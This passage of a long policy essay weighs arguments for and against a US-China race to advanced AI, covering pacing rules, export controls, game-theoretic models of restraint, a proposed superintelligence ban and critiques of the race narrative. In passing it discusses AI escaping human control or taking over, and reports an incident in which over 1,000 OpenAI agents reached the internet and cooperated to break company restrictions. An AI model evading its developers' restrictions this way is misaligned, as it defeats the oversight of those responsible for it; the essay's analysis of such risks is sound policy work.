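The government could also stop a company from releasing a model, or even from training one, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States would mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused. This puts Amodei directly at odds with Trump, who wants to override state laws.

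The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates its effect if the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout, Lifland expects delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. The company's other measure, holding back one large training run by six weeks while research continues, causes a delay of only two or three days in his model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, but his estimates suggest that a modest-sounding rule can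 achieve little once AI is speeding up its own development.

### Slowing within the lead

Amodei thinks any slowdown in AI development by democracies should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies slow by more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would run the alignment risks that American labs are trying to avoid and, if those risks did not materialize, could dominate democracies militarily.

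Let *L* be the lead in months of model capability, and let *s* be the number of months by which a slowdown delays American labs in reaching a given level. If Chinese labs keep to their own pace, the lead that remains is

*L* − *s*,

and the rule says that *s* must not be larger than *L*.

If the US leads China by eight months, a slowdown of five months, about the most that Lifland expects from the waiting period, leaves a lead of three. But if the lead is really four months, the same slowdown puts China one month ahead, and the US government may not find out until a Chinese lab releases the better model. A government that thinks the lead is between four and eight months can therefore safely slow down by less than four months, even if the lead is really eight.

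Even the favourable case is awkward for Anthropic, because its *2028* paper treats a China that is "only a few months behind" as the bad scenario, partly for safety reasons. The paper warns that when the two sides are nearly level, labs feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. If America slowed until its lead was three months, it would put itself in that position. A binding law would keep individual labs from cutting corners, but only as long as Congress didn't repeal it out of the same fear. The rule sets a maximum for the slowdown but leaves open how much lead to hold in reserve.

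It may also be too strict, because it assumes that Chinese labs keep moving at the same speed when American ones slow down. *America First*, a Substack essay about the lab employees' appeal, observes that the case for coordinating with China rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake. Anthropic says Chinese labs have kept up partly by distilling American models. A lab that catches up by copying runs out of better models to copy, so in the four-month case China might catch up without going ahead. That depends on how much Chinese labs rely on copying, which Ding thinks Anthropic exaggerates.

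### Why export controls matter so much

Amodei hopes for a slowdown that gives an extra year or two, but in May Anthropic estimated that America led by "at least several months". Under his rule, America can't slow down that much unless China slows too or the lead grows.

Export controls are meant to lengthen the lead. If they delayed Chinese labs by a further ten months, an eight-month lead would become eighteen months, and the same five-month slowdown would leave thirteen, which is within the range of Anthropic's good scenario. This is why a company that wants to slow down at home can sound so hawkish about China.

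The company has held this position for some time. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases in early 2025 made the controls "even more existentially important", a line quoted in his interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He said there that the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier now had one Chinese counterpart. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Talent and electricity may matter too, but the US government has little control over China's supply of either.

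The *2028* paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. If that is right, China can't soon replace the American chips it loses. The September essay called for Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Part 2 backs three bills on chips. Others measure the lead itself in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one and concludes that it looks large enough to allow pacing.

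Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than any lead America could plausibly get, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. In his view, only an agreement with China would allow a slowdown that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If Beijing insisted on racing anyway, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's rule, so the two disagree less about China than about how hard alignment is. Chip controls might provide enough time if alignment takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten.

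Amodei also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise fits poorly with the rule because it has no condition about what China is doing. The rule therefore applies only as long as he remains confident that AI can be built safely in the time available.

### Who decides, and what counts as a lead

Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and believes that Amodei means what he writes. But Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, and that the company can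 revise any proposal that gets in its way.

Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Matching the staff's pay would make them dependent on funders with a stake in it. The arrangement reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until the energy company collapsed in scandal.

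Part 2 answers some of this. Under its principles, evaluators would be compulsory, official or licensed testers would work alongside them, and the government could block a model. The waiting period is also hard to see as a favour to Anthropic, because the lab with the best model has the most to gain from using it to develop the next one, and Karpf himself says that lab is Anthropic. However, a speed limit for everyone also makes it harder for a rival to overtake. The question of pay remains, as does the gap between the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require and the 14 that his company is trying out. Karpf would probably call that commercial ambition. Amodei could say that a lab that slows down much more than its rivals just loses its influence, and the 14 days fit either explanation.

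Karpf would prefer regulators who enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. That would settle who controls the pace, but even a regulator with no stake in Anthropic would have to decide how much America can slow down before China catches up.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, and that it needs drones and cyber defences as good as China's. But he asks what the lead is in, since the country with the best model may have fewer robots and factories. He thinks the lead that matters is a specific gap that changes what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. Amodei's AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and a way to reach the battlefield, which a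 high benchmark score doesn't provide.

Anthropic can reply that by naming four fronts it already accepts that capability alone is not enough. It can also argue that better models speed up research on chips, materials and weapons, so a lead in capability helps on the other fronts too. Bauschard would answer that this still has to be shown for each case, and for drones Amodei only asserts it in a clause. The objection also implies, though Bauschard doesn't say so, that America can be more cautious than the rule allows. If being a few months behind on models rarely leads to military defeat, America could recover from slowing by a month or two too much.

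Bauschard finds a deeper contradiction in the essay, which says advanced AI may slip out of human control when the subject is safety but treats it as an obedient weapon of the state when the subject is China. Amodei does mention both possibilities. He expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks first and to dominate militarily only if they survive them. But he assumes that American labs are "carefully preventing" those risks. Shultz calls this patently untrue, citing OpenAI's admission, days after the essay, of six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. Amodei's own account of the swarm makes it hard to disagree with Shultz. If American labs are not yet preventing these risks, a lead helps safety only to the extent that they use it to slow down.

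## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want America to have a long lead so that it can use part of that lead to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that in a race to superintelligence a long lead would be dangerous in itself, and that even the winner could be ruined. They oppose the kind of Manhattan Project that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. They accept the forecasts behind it and ask what else would have to be true if those forecasts were right.

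### The Manhattan Trap

A race looks rational if you believe two things: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage over every other military, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Both beliefs are needed, because a crash programme is justified only if the advantage is that large and rival states are also pursuing it.

Winning the race would give a state a decisive military advantage only if AI's military power jumped very quickly. If it rose gradually, other states could keep up, or interfere while they still had the means. The system would also have to prevent a nuclear power from retaliating.

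Now suppose America starts such a project. If Chinese leaders hold the same two beliefs, they expect to lose their nuclear deterrent, and their security with it, when the project succeeds. A limited strike on data centres and chip plants might look less dangerous to them than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war:

- China has not grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and America has no reason to.
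- America hides the project. But the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China believes it can win. But that takes a close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

This weakens the case for using a lead to work on safety, because a lead large enough for that also gives the follower the most reason to attack. Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the model, America gains little by being first, and if they can't, China may turn to force. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 hope that AI would bring democracies "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union fell. They think such statements give Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry. Amodei's 2026 plan is more modest, but Beijing may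 still judge it by the earlier hope.

Even if there is no war and America builds the system first, America still has to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the system is to escape control. They claim only that an escape is more likely, and would be worse, if the system is as powerful as the case for racing assumes. It would be worse because a system that can defeat any army can also defeat the army of the country that built it. It is more likely because an AI that improves too fast for rivals to catch up may also improve too fast for its owners' methods of control, which was also an objection to the unrecoverable lead Brose describes.

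Even an obedient system would take its orders from someone, whether a company, a project director or a part of the security establishment. Whoever gave the orders would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as America would have over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. Sutskever had a similar fear about Musk in 2017. An AI that always obeyed its operators would remove a check that nuclear weapons left in place. Presidents have controlled those weapons since 1945 without making themselves dictators, but a president can't police a city with warheads and has to rely on soldiers, who may refuse an illegal order.

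Katzke and Futerman would want such an AI to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and they doubt that a country working in secret and in a hurry could figure out how to make it do so. If they are right, premise 3 of the race argument is doubtful, because a democracy's lead is better than a dictatorship's only if the country remains a democracy after winning.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

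Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: being overtaken, war and loss of control. Being overtaken is the simplest. At most one country can win, and it might not be America. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but fear that American talk of a race could push it to start. America would then have created a serious competitor, and might lose to it.

They are less sure that AI would escape control. They cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but they don't treat any of these outcomes as certain. Their concern is how a race would affect officials' judgement. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in March 2025 and warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall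 behind. Less than two months earlier, Wang had taken out the advertisement telling Trump to win "the AI War".

Two of the three authors had already made a longer case in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). They grant what supporters of a race usually assume: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets it, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They then describe five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AGI could take over. Whoever controls an aligned one could misuse it. A rival could attack to stop AGI from being completed. A series of smaller shocks could break down the systems that societies depend on. Or people could hand over power to AI bit by bit, for sensible reasons, until they had no power left.

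Solving alignment would remove only the first of these. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which faster AI research does little to speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the five rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. This is only partly true. Misuse, as they describe it, depends on AGI giving its owner a decisive advantage, which they later question. War requires only that leaders believe in that advantage.

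Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer a common defence of speed, that researchers can't learn to align powerful AI until they have powerful AI to study. Even if that is true, researchers need time with each generation of models, and a race that doubles the pace of development halves the time they get before a stronger model arrives. Much safety research is also meant to establish whether a model is too dangerous to build or release, which is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. Amodei could agree with this, since he too wants more time with models he calls a gold mine. But he wants to use the lead to get that time, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing for the lead leaves less of it.

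They doubt that the winner would gain dominance, but for a different reason from Fearon's. If AI ability were measured in numbered levels, an AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner may need to be very far ahead, which is difficult when a rival can distil or steal the leading model. In 2025, they put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the best-equipped states.

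### Why they think restraint can work

Katzke and Futerman argue that these dangers make the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so someone could accept all the dangers and still think the race inevitable. But if racing is bad enough for the winner, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and would race only if it expected the other to.

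In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, so a country doesn't need to be certain that its rival will hold back. This is why they think an agreement could survive imperfect inspections.

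The result depends heavily on the numbers, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show without quite meaning to. They start from the prisoner's dilemma and revise its values as their argument proceeds:

| Outcome for one country | The race argument's view | After counting the dangers and doubting the prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
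| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's third column already includes the dangers of a race, yet racing is still never the worse choice. If the rival holds back, the two choices are worth the same, and if the rival races, racing is better by one. Holding back can be the better choice only in the last column, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks further. Even then, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of the rival doing the same is above one third. They warn readers to trust only the order of the values. But the last step also changes the order, so their conclusion depends on how much cooperation could help.

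Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a way to avoid this dependence but set it aside. Human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between two countries were likely enough to end in extinction, it would be worth less than the 0 for holding back alone, and a country should refuse to race even if its rival won't stop. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton as a precedent. When discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that chance. Katzke and Futerman don't expect governments to reason like Compton, and they base their case on national self-interest.

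### From safety research to a ban

Opponents of the race want different things because they disagree about how bad the danger is and whether restraint can last. Rendall and colleagues recommend the least. They want the United States to put safety first at home, work on it with other countries and bring Chinese experts into existing forums. They also want it to give away any solution to alignment that it finds, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Their precedent is the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They doubt that limits on AI's abilities would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually.

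Sharing alignment methods may be harder than sharing nuclear weapon locks. A permissive action link didn't make a Soviet warhead more powerful, but a method that makes AI do what its owner intends also makes it more useful for both work and war. A government that feared China would hesitate to share such a method, however much it wanted Chinese AI to stay under control.

Katzke and Futerman would go further, with a treaty against only superintelligence projects, backed by inspections. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

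Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, whichever country built it. If they are right, a country has no reason to race, even if its rival certainly will, but it has a very strong reason to stop the rival. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement would need little enforcement of this kind, because leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat. But every leader would have to understand it, which is too much to rely on if a single violation would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes.

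In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The government would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else. A few employees of the leading labs endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes one of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games".

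The bill sets a low bar for superintelligence, closer to the usual meaning of AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions.

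Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection is fair, because *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Sanders could reply that this incident is why he wants a ban, but the ban would then cover some existing AI as well as superintelligence.

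Some people who share his worries oppose the bill or withhold support. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

The case against racing only partly supports a pause by America alone, since in Katzke and Futerman's game the country that holds back alone does worst. Roll Call reports that Casar, asked about people who want an international deal first, replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't address what China would do. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) expects Chinese labs to slow down when American ones do, since they advance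 largely by copying. If he is right, pausing alone would hurt America less than it does in the game.

In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January 2027, though Trump could still veto it.

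### If only one side sees the danger

Countries can escape a trust dilemma only if they know they are in one. A government that believes superintelligence would be decisive but not that it is dangerous will race even if its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that sees neither the advantage nor the danger isn't racing for superintelligence, so there is no one to race against. They also argue that the reasons superintelligence would be decisive are reasons to fear it, and that a rational state that understands them will recognize the danger.

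But a leader can accept only half of the argument, as Trump does when he says that whoever wins AI wins but calls warnings about AI a hoax. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have never dealt with one. That makes them less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

A government can also understand the danger and still race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, America thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if America doesn't. If America considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent would reverse the decision. So even two governments that accept the argument need some assurance that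 the other won't build superintelligence.

The dangers, however, don't depend on both sides believing in them. An AI can escape from a government that thought escape was impossible, and a rival may attack even if only the rival believes in the prize. Mutual belief matters for the remedy, so if Beijing or Washington is unconvinced, that is a reason to expect a race, but not to think the race would go well.

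Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think nobody can be certain of that, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race because it has less to fear. This is plausible if the rival races out of fear, but much less so if it wants the benefits of winning for itself. Against such a rival, the modest advice from Rendall and colleagues holds up best, because a working alignment method could prevent a disaster even in a country that never agreed to slow down, if its labs used the method.

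### Power short of superintelligence

Most of what Trump and Zuckerberg want from AI doesn't require superintelligence. Better models can speed up growth, win customers and improve weapons well before they can overwhelm a nuclear power. A government could therefore accept the Manhattan Trap argument in full and still push its labs to go as fast as possible for now.

Katzke and Futerman don't object to that aim. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general lead in technology, which they described in late 2024 as the main goal of American policy, and say America can pursue the lead without the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wouldn't call the pursuit of a general lead a race. They write that a race has a finish and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Countries that fall behind in ordinary competition are not at the winner's mercy and may catch up later.

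This answer weakens the case for speed. If the winner gains only a stronger economy and a better army, the harm *H* of a rival's lead in the earlier inequality is much smaller, and so is the risk of catastrophe worth taking to prevent it. Supporters of the race can't defend speed by its ordinary benefits and then justify the risks by claiming that a rival's lead would be unrecoverable.

But Katzke and Futerman's distinction was easier to draw in 2024 than it is now. They imagined a state project in its own giant data centres, which inspectors could tell apart from civilian AI. They already thought arms control for AI in general was unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are almost indistinguishable. By Amodei's account, recursive self-improvement has since begun inside the companies that sell AI to everyone else. A model that writes software for a bank can also help build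 its own successor in the same data centres. A government that wants to keep the first kind of work can't end the second by closing a separate project, and a rival can't tell from satellite pictures which is going on.

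## The case that the race story is wrong or self-serving

Katzke and Futerman take the prospect of a race seriously and argue that America should stay out of it. Other critics doubt the description itself. Some say "race" is the wrong word for two countries developing a technology with thousands of uses. Others say companies and officials promoted the idea because it helped them win contracts or avoid rules. Either claim could be true without the other, since companies and officials can benefit from promoting an accurate idea, and people can spread a mistaken one without gaining from it.

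### What it would mean to win

The AI Action Plan says that America must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object that the space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, whereas either country can keep working on AI whatever the other builds. The two law professors think a leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Brose's unrecoverable lead would also require one of these acts. Arbel and Tokson write that if policymakers have that in mind, they should tell the public.

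Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, reaches a similar view in his letter for 2025. He expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence, just as other countries followed America in building the bomb. Sam Roggeveen quotes him in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Roggeveen argues that the race for the bomb mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first, but that it mattered much less who came second or third in the Cold War. He concludes that how much the AI race matters depends on whether AI will outdo nuclear weapons, and on whether America and China are already in a struggle like the Second World War.

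The history of the atomic bomb favours Wang's view that the contest has no finish line. Only America had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use it to stop the Soviet programme, so even a monopoly on a decisive weapon gave way to a long rivalry. But a contest without a finish line can still have a moment when it matters a great deal who is ahead.

### Why speeding up can help the follower

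Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI lab that speeds up often doesn't leave its rivals further behind, because they soon learn what it has learned. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Rivals can also copy covertly. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through the fraudulent accounts that three Chinese labs used to distil its models.

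Their best example involves no copying. It shows that a company can keep its method secret but can't sell a product without revealing that the product is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed every other lab that the approach paid off, which researchers had only suspected until then. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

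Some leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down have kept the leaders ahead. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, access to models and researchers who change jobs. Ideas do spread that way, but frontier AI also needs data centres, which don't, and chips made by those same machines. Arbel and Tokson answer that o1 moved the contest from compute towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves. American companies don't seem to agree that compute now matters less, since they are expected to spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing next year.

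Hyams expects Chinese labs to slow down if American ones do, because they rely on copying. On CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin agrees that they would slow down and calls the belief that China would race on "complete BS". But Arbel and Tokson's account of o1 suggests otherwise, because the more Chinese labs can innovate for themselves, the less an American slowdown would hold them back.

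Arbel and Tokson respond to the argument about recursive self-improvement that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that hardware and electricity will limit how fast AI can improve itself. Suppose the leader gains 8 points of ability in one half-year, then 4, 2 and 1 in the next three. A follower that stays six months behind trails by 8 points at first but by only 1 at the end. If the gains grew instead, the gap would widen, as Brose expects. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026, and by September Amodei reported that self-improvement had begun and that progress was speeding up. So far the evidence is against them, though the limits they describe may still take hold.

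Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who is among the harshest critics of the race story, finds it "plausible that at some point there is a phase change", after which the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). That is a large concession, because people who want to speed up AI development say this point is close.

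### Who puts AI to use

In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast recorded in June, neither guest accepts the word "race". Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology, says that calling it a race lumps several contests together. He expects America to stay ahead in software and in the search for new methods. He favours China in robots and self-driving vehicles, since it makes most kinds of component and has the most factories where robots can work. Robots at work also produce data for training the next generation of robots.

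R. David Edelman, who handled cyber diplomacy in the Obama White House, thinks power comes from spreading AI through an economy. His example is 5G, the mobile network standard. America invested heavily and built the networks, but its security officials despaired at having to rely on foreign hardware. Edelman also says American companies privately admit that they run Chinese open-weight models, despite their unease, because the models cost 5 percent as much as American ones.

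This is close to Ding's argument about electricity, and it has the same limit. Adoption may decide which country grows richer, but in some fields the best model could matter as soon as it exists. Chan himself wants America to keep its lead in cyber capabilities. He says it would be bad for America if China were first to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and tried it on American defences.

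The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees "two barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between superpowers, which only money and physics restrain. He and the critics disagree less than their titles suggest. His description requires only that rivals push each other to go faster, which can happen without a finish line, as in most arms races. The race argument also depends on premise 2, that the leader gains something large and lasting, and the critics' objections to the word "race" are really objections to that premise.

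### What a country gets for dropping its rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether dropping safety rules makes a country more secure. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the bet that an extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight. The bet succeeds only if a burst of speed turns into a lasting lead, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and being first adds more security than careless releases take away.

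Abiri thinks all three are false. On a public site where users vote between the answers of rival models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. He attributes the shrinking lead to cheaper training, open releases and the movement of staff between labs and countries. A country that drops its rules therefore takes on lasting risks to gain a few months. Abiri admits that doing so might still be rational if a year's lead let a country secure its infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence. But he expects that rivals would get the same abilities within months, as would criminals and terrorists whom the rules might have stopped.

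His evidence on whether rules slow developers is weaker. British firms that tested financial products under a regulator's supervision got authorization 40 percent faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. These figures show that regulators can do reviews quickly, but they can't show that a review takes less time than no review, the comparison the labs care about.

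One of Abiri's examples also helps his opponents. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they assessed its security. This undermines the common claim that Chinese labs face no rules, but it also shows that a safety review can delay a model by half a year. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that Sacks said in June that the American lead was six to nine months and warned that too much regulation could lose it. Abiri notes that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. The delay therefore depends heavily on how the rules are written, so Sacks would have to name the rule he objects to and estimate the delay it would cause.

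### How companies sold the race in Washington

Ó hÉigeartaigh's May 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* examines the claim that China is racing America to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries compete over technology.

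In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed it with *When the Chips Are Down*, which traces how the technology industry used the story to seek policies it wanted. One of them also wrote Transformer's article on the subject, which draws largely on the paper. Their method is to go through advertisements, white papers, testimony and policy submissions, note what each speaker said about China and what the speaker was asking for, and then compare the story with what Chinese policy documents say. These are some of the cases, with wording from OpenAI's submission that Abiri quotes:

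| Date | Speaker | Claim about China | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in public funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Limits on innovation such as facial recognition would put America behind | Lighter rules after a privacy scandal |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | California's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead" | Defeat of the bill |
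| January 2025 | Scale AI, in its newspaper advertisement | China's AI abilities were surging | A five-point plan for the new president |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, in its submission on the AI Action Plan | The Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Faster data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | Some policies would give China "global AI superiority" | Election of candidates who favour the industry |

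One official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million.

The record shows who told the race story and what they wanted, but not how much they changed anyone's mind. California's governor vetoed the safety bill in September 2024, though he had other grounds for doing so. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) addresses influence more directly, through a thematic analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and several senators then made the same link, but they may already have agreed with the witnesses.

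Governments also had their own reasons to tell the story. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* holds that industry has mainly used talk of an arms race to resist regulation. A 2025 literature review on the "AI cold war" by He and Heeks finds that officials and policy commentators largely drive that story, because they see AI as a matter of national security. Government and industry are hard to separate, however. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the national commission that in 2021 urged a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, and many of its members were industry insiders.

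The industry also disagrees about what follows from the race. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic says it wins by keeping them from China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, the race is rarely the real reason for a policy. On September 15, 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The second statement doesn't follow from the first, because Congress could reject a moratorium and still regulate the companies.

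Voters don't seem to be demanding speed. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, was founded by Schmidt and wants America to outcompete China, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. But neither option mentioned China or specified how much slower AI would develop. Someone who wants safety rules may also want America to stay ahead, and might choose differently if told that the rules would make it lose that lead.

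### Whether it matters who profits

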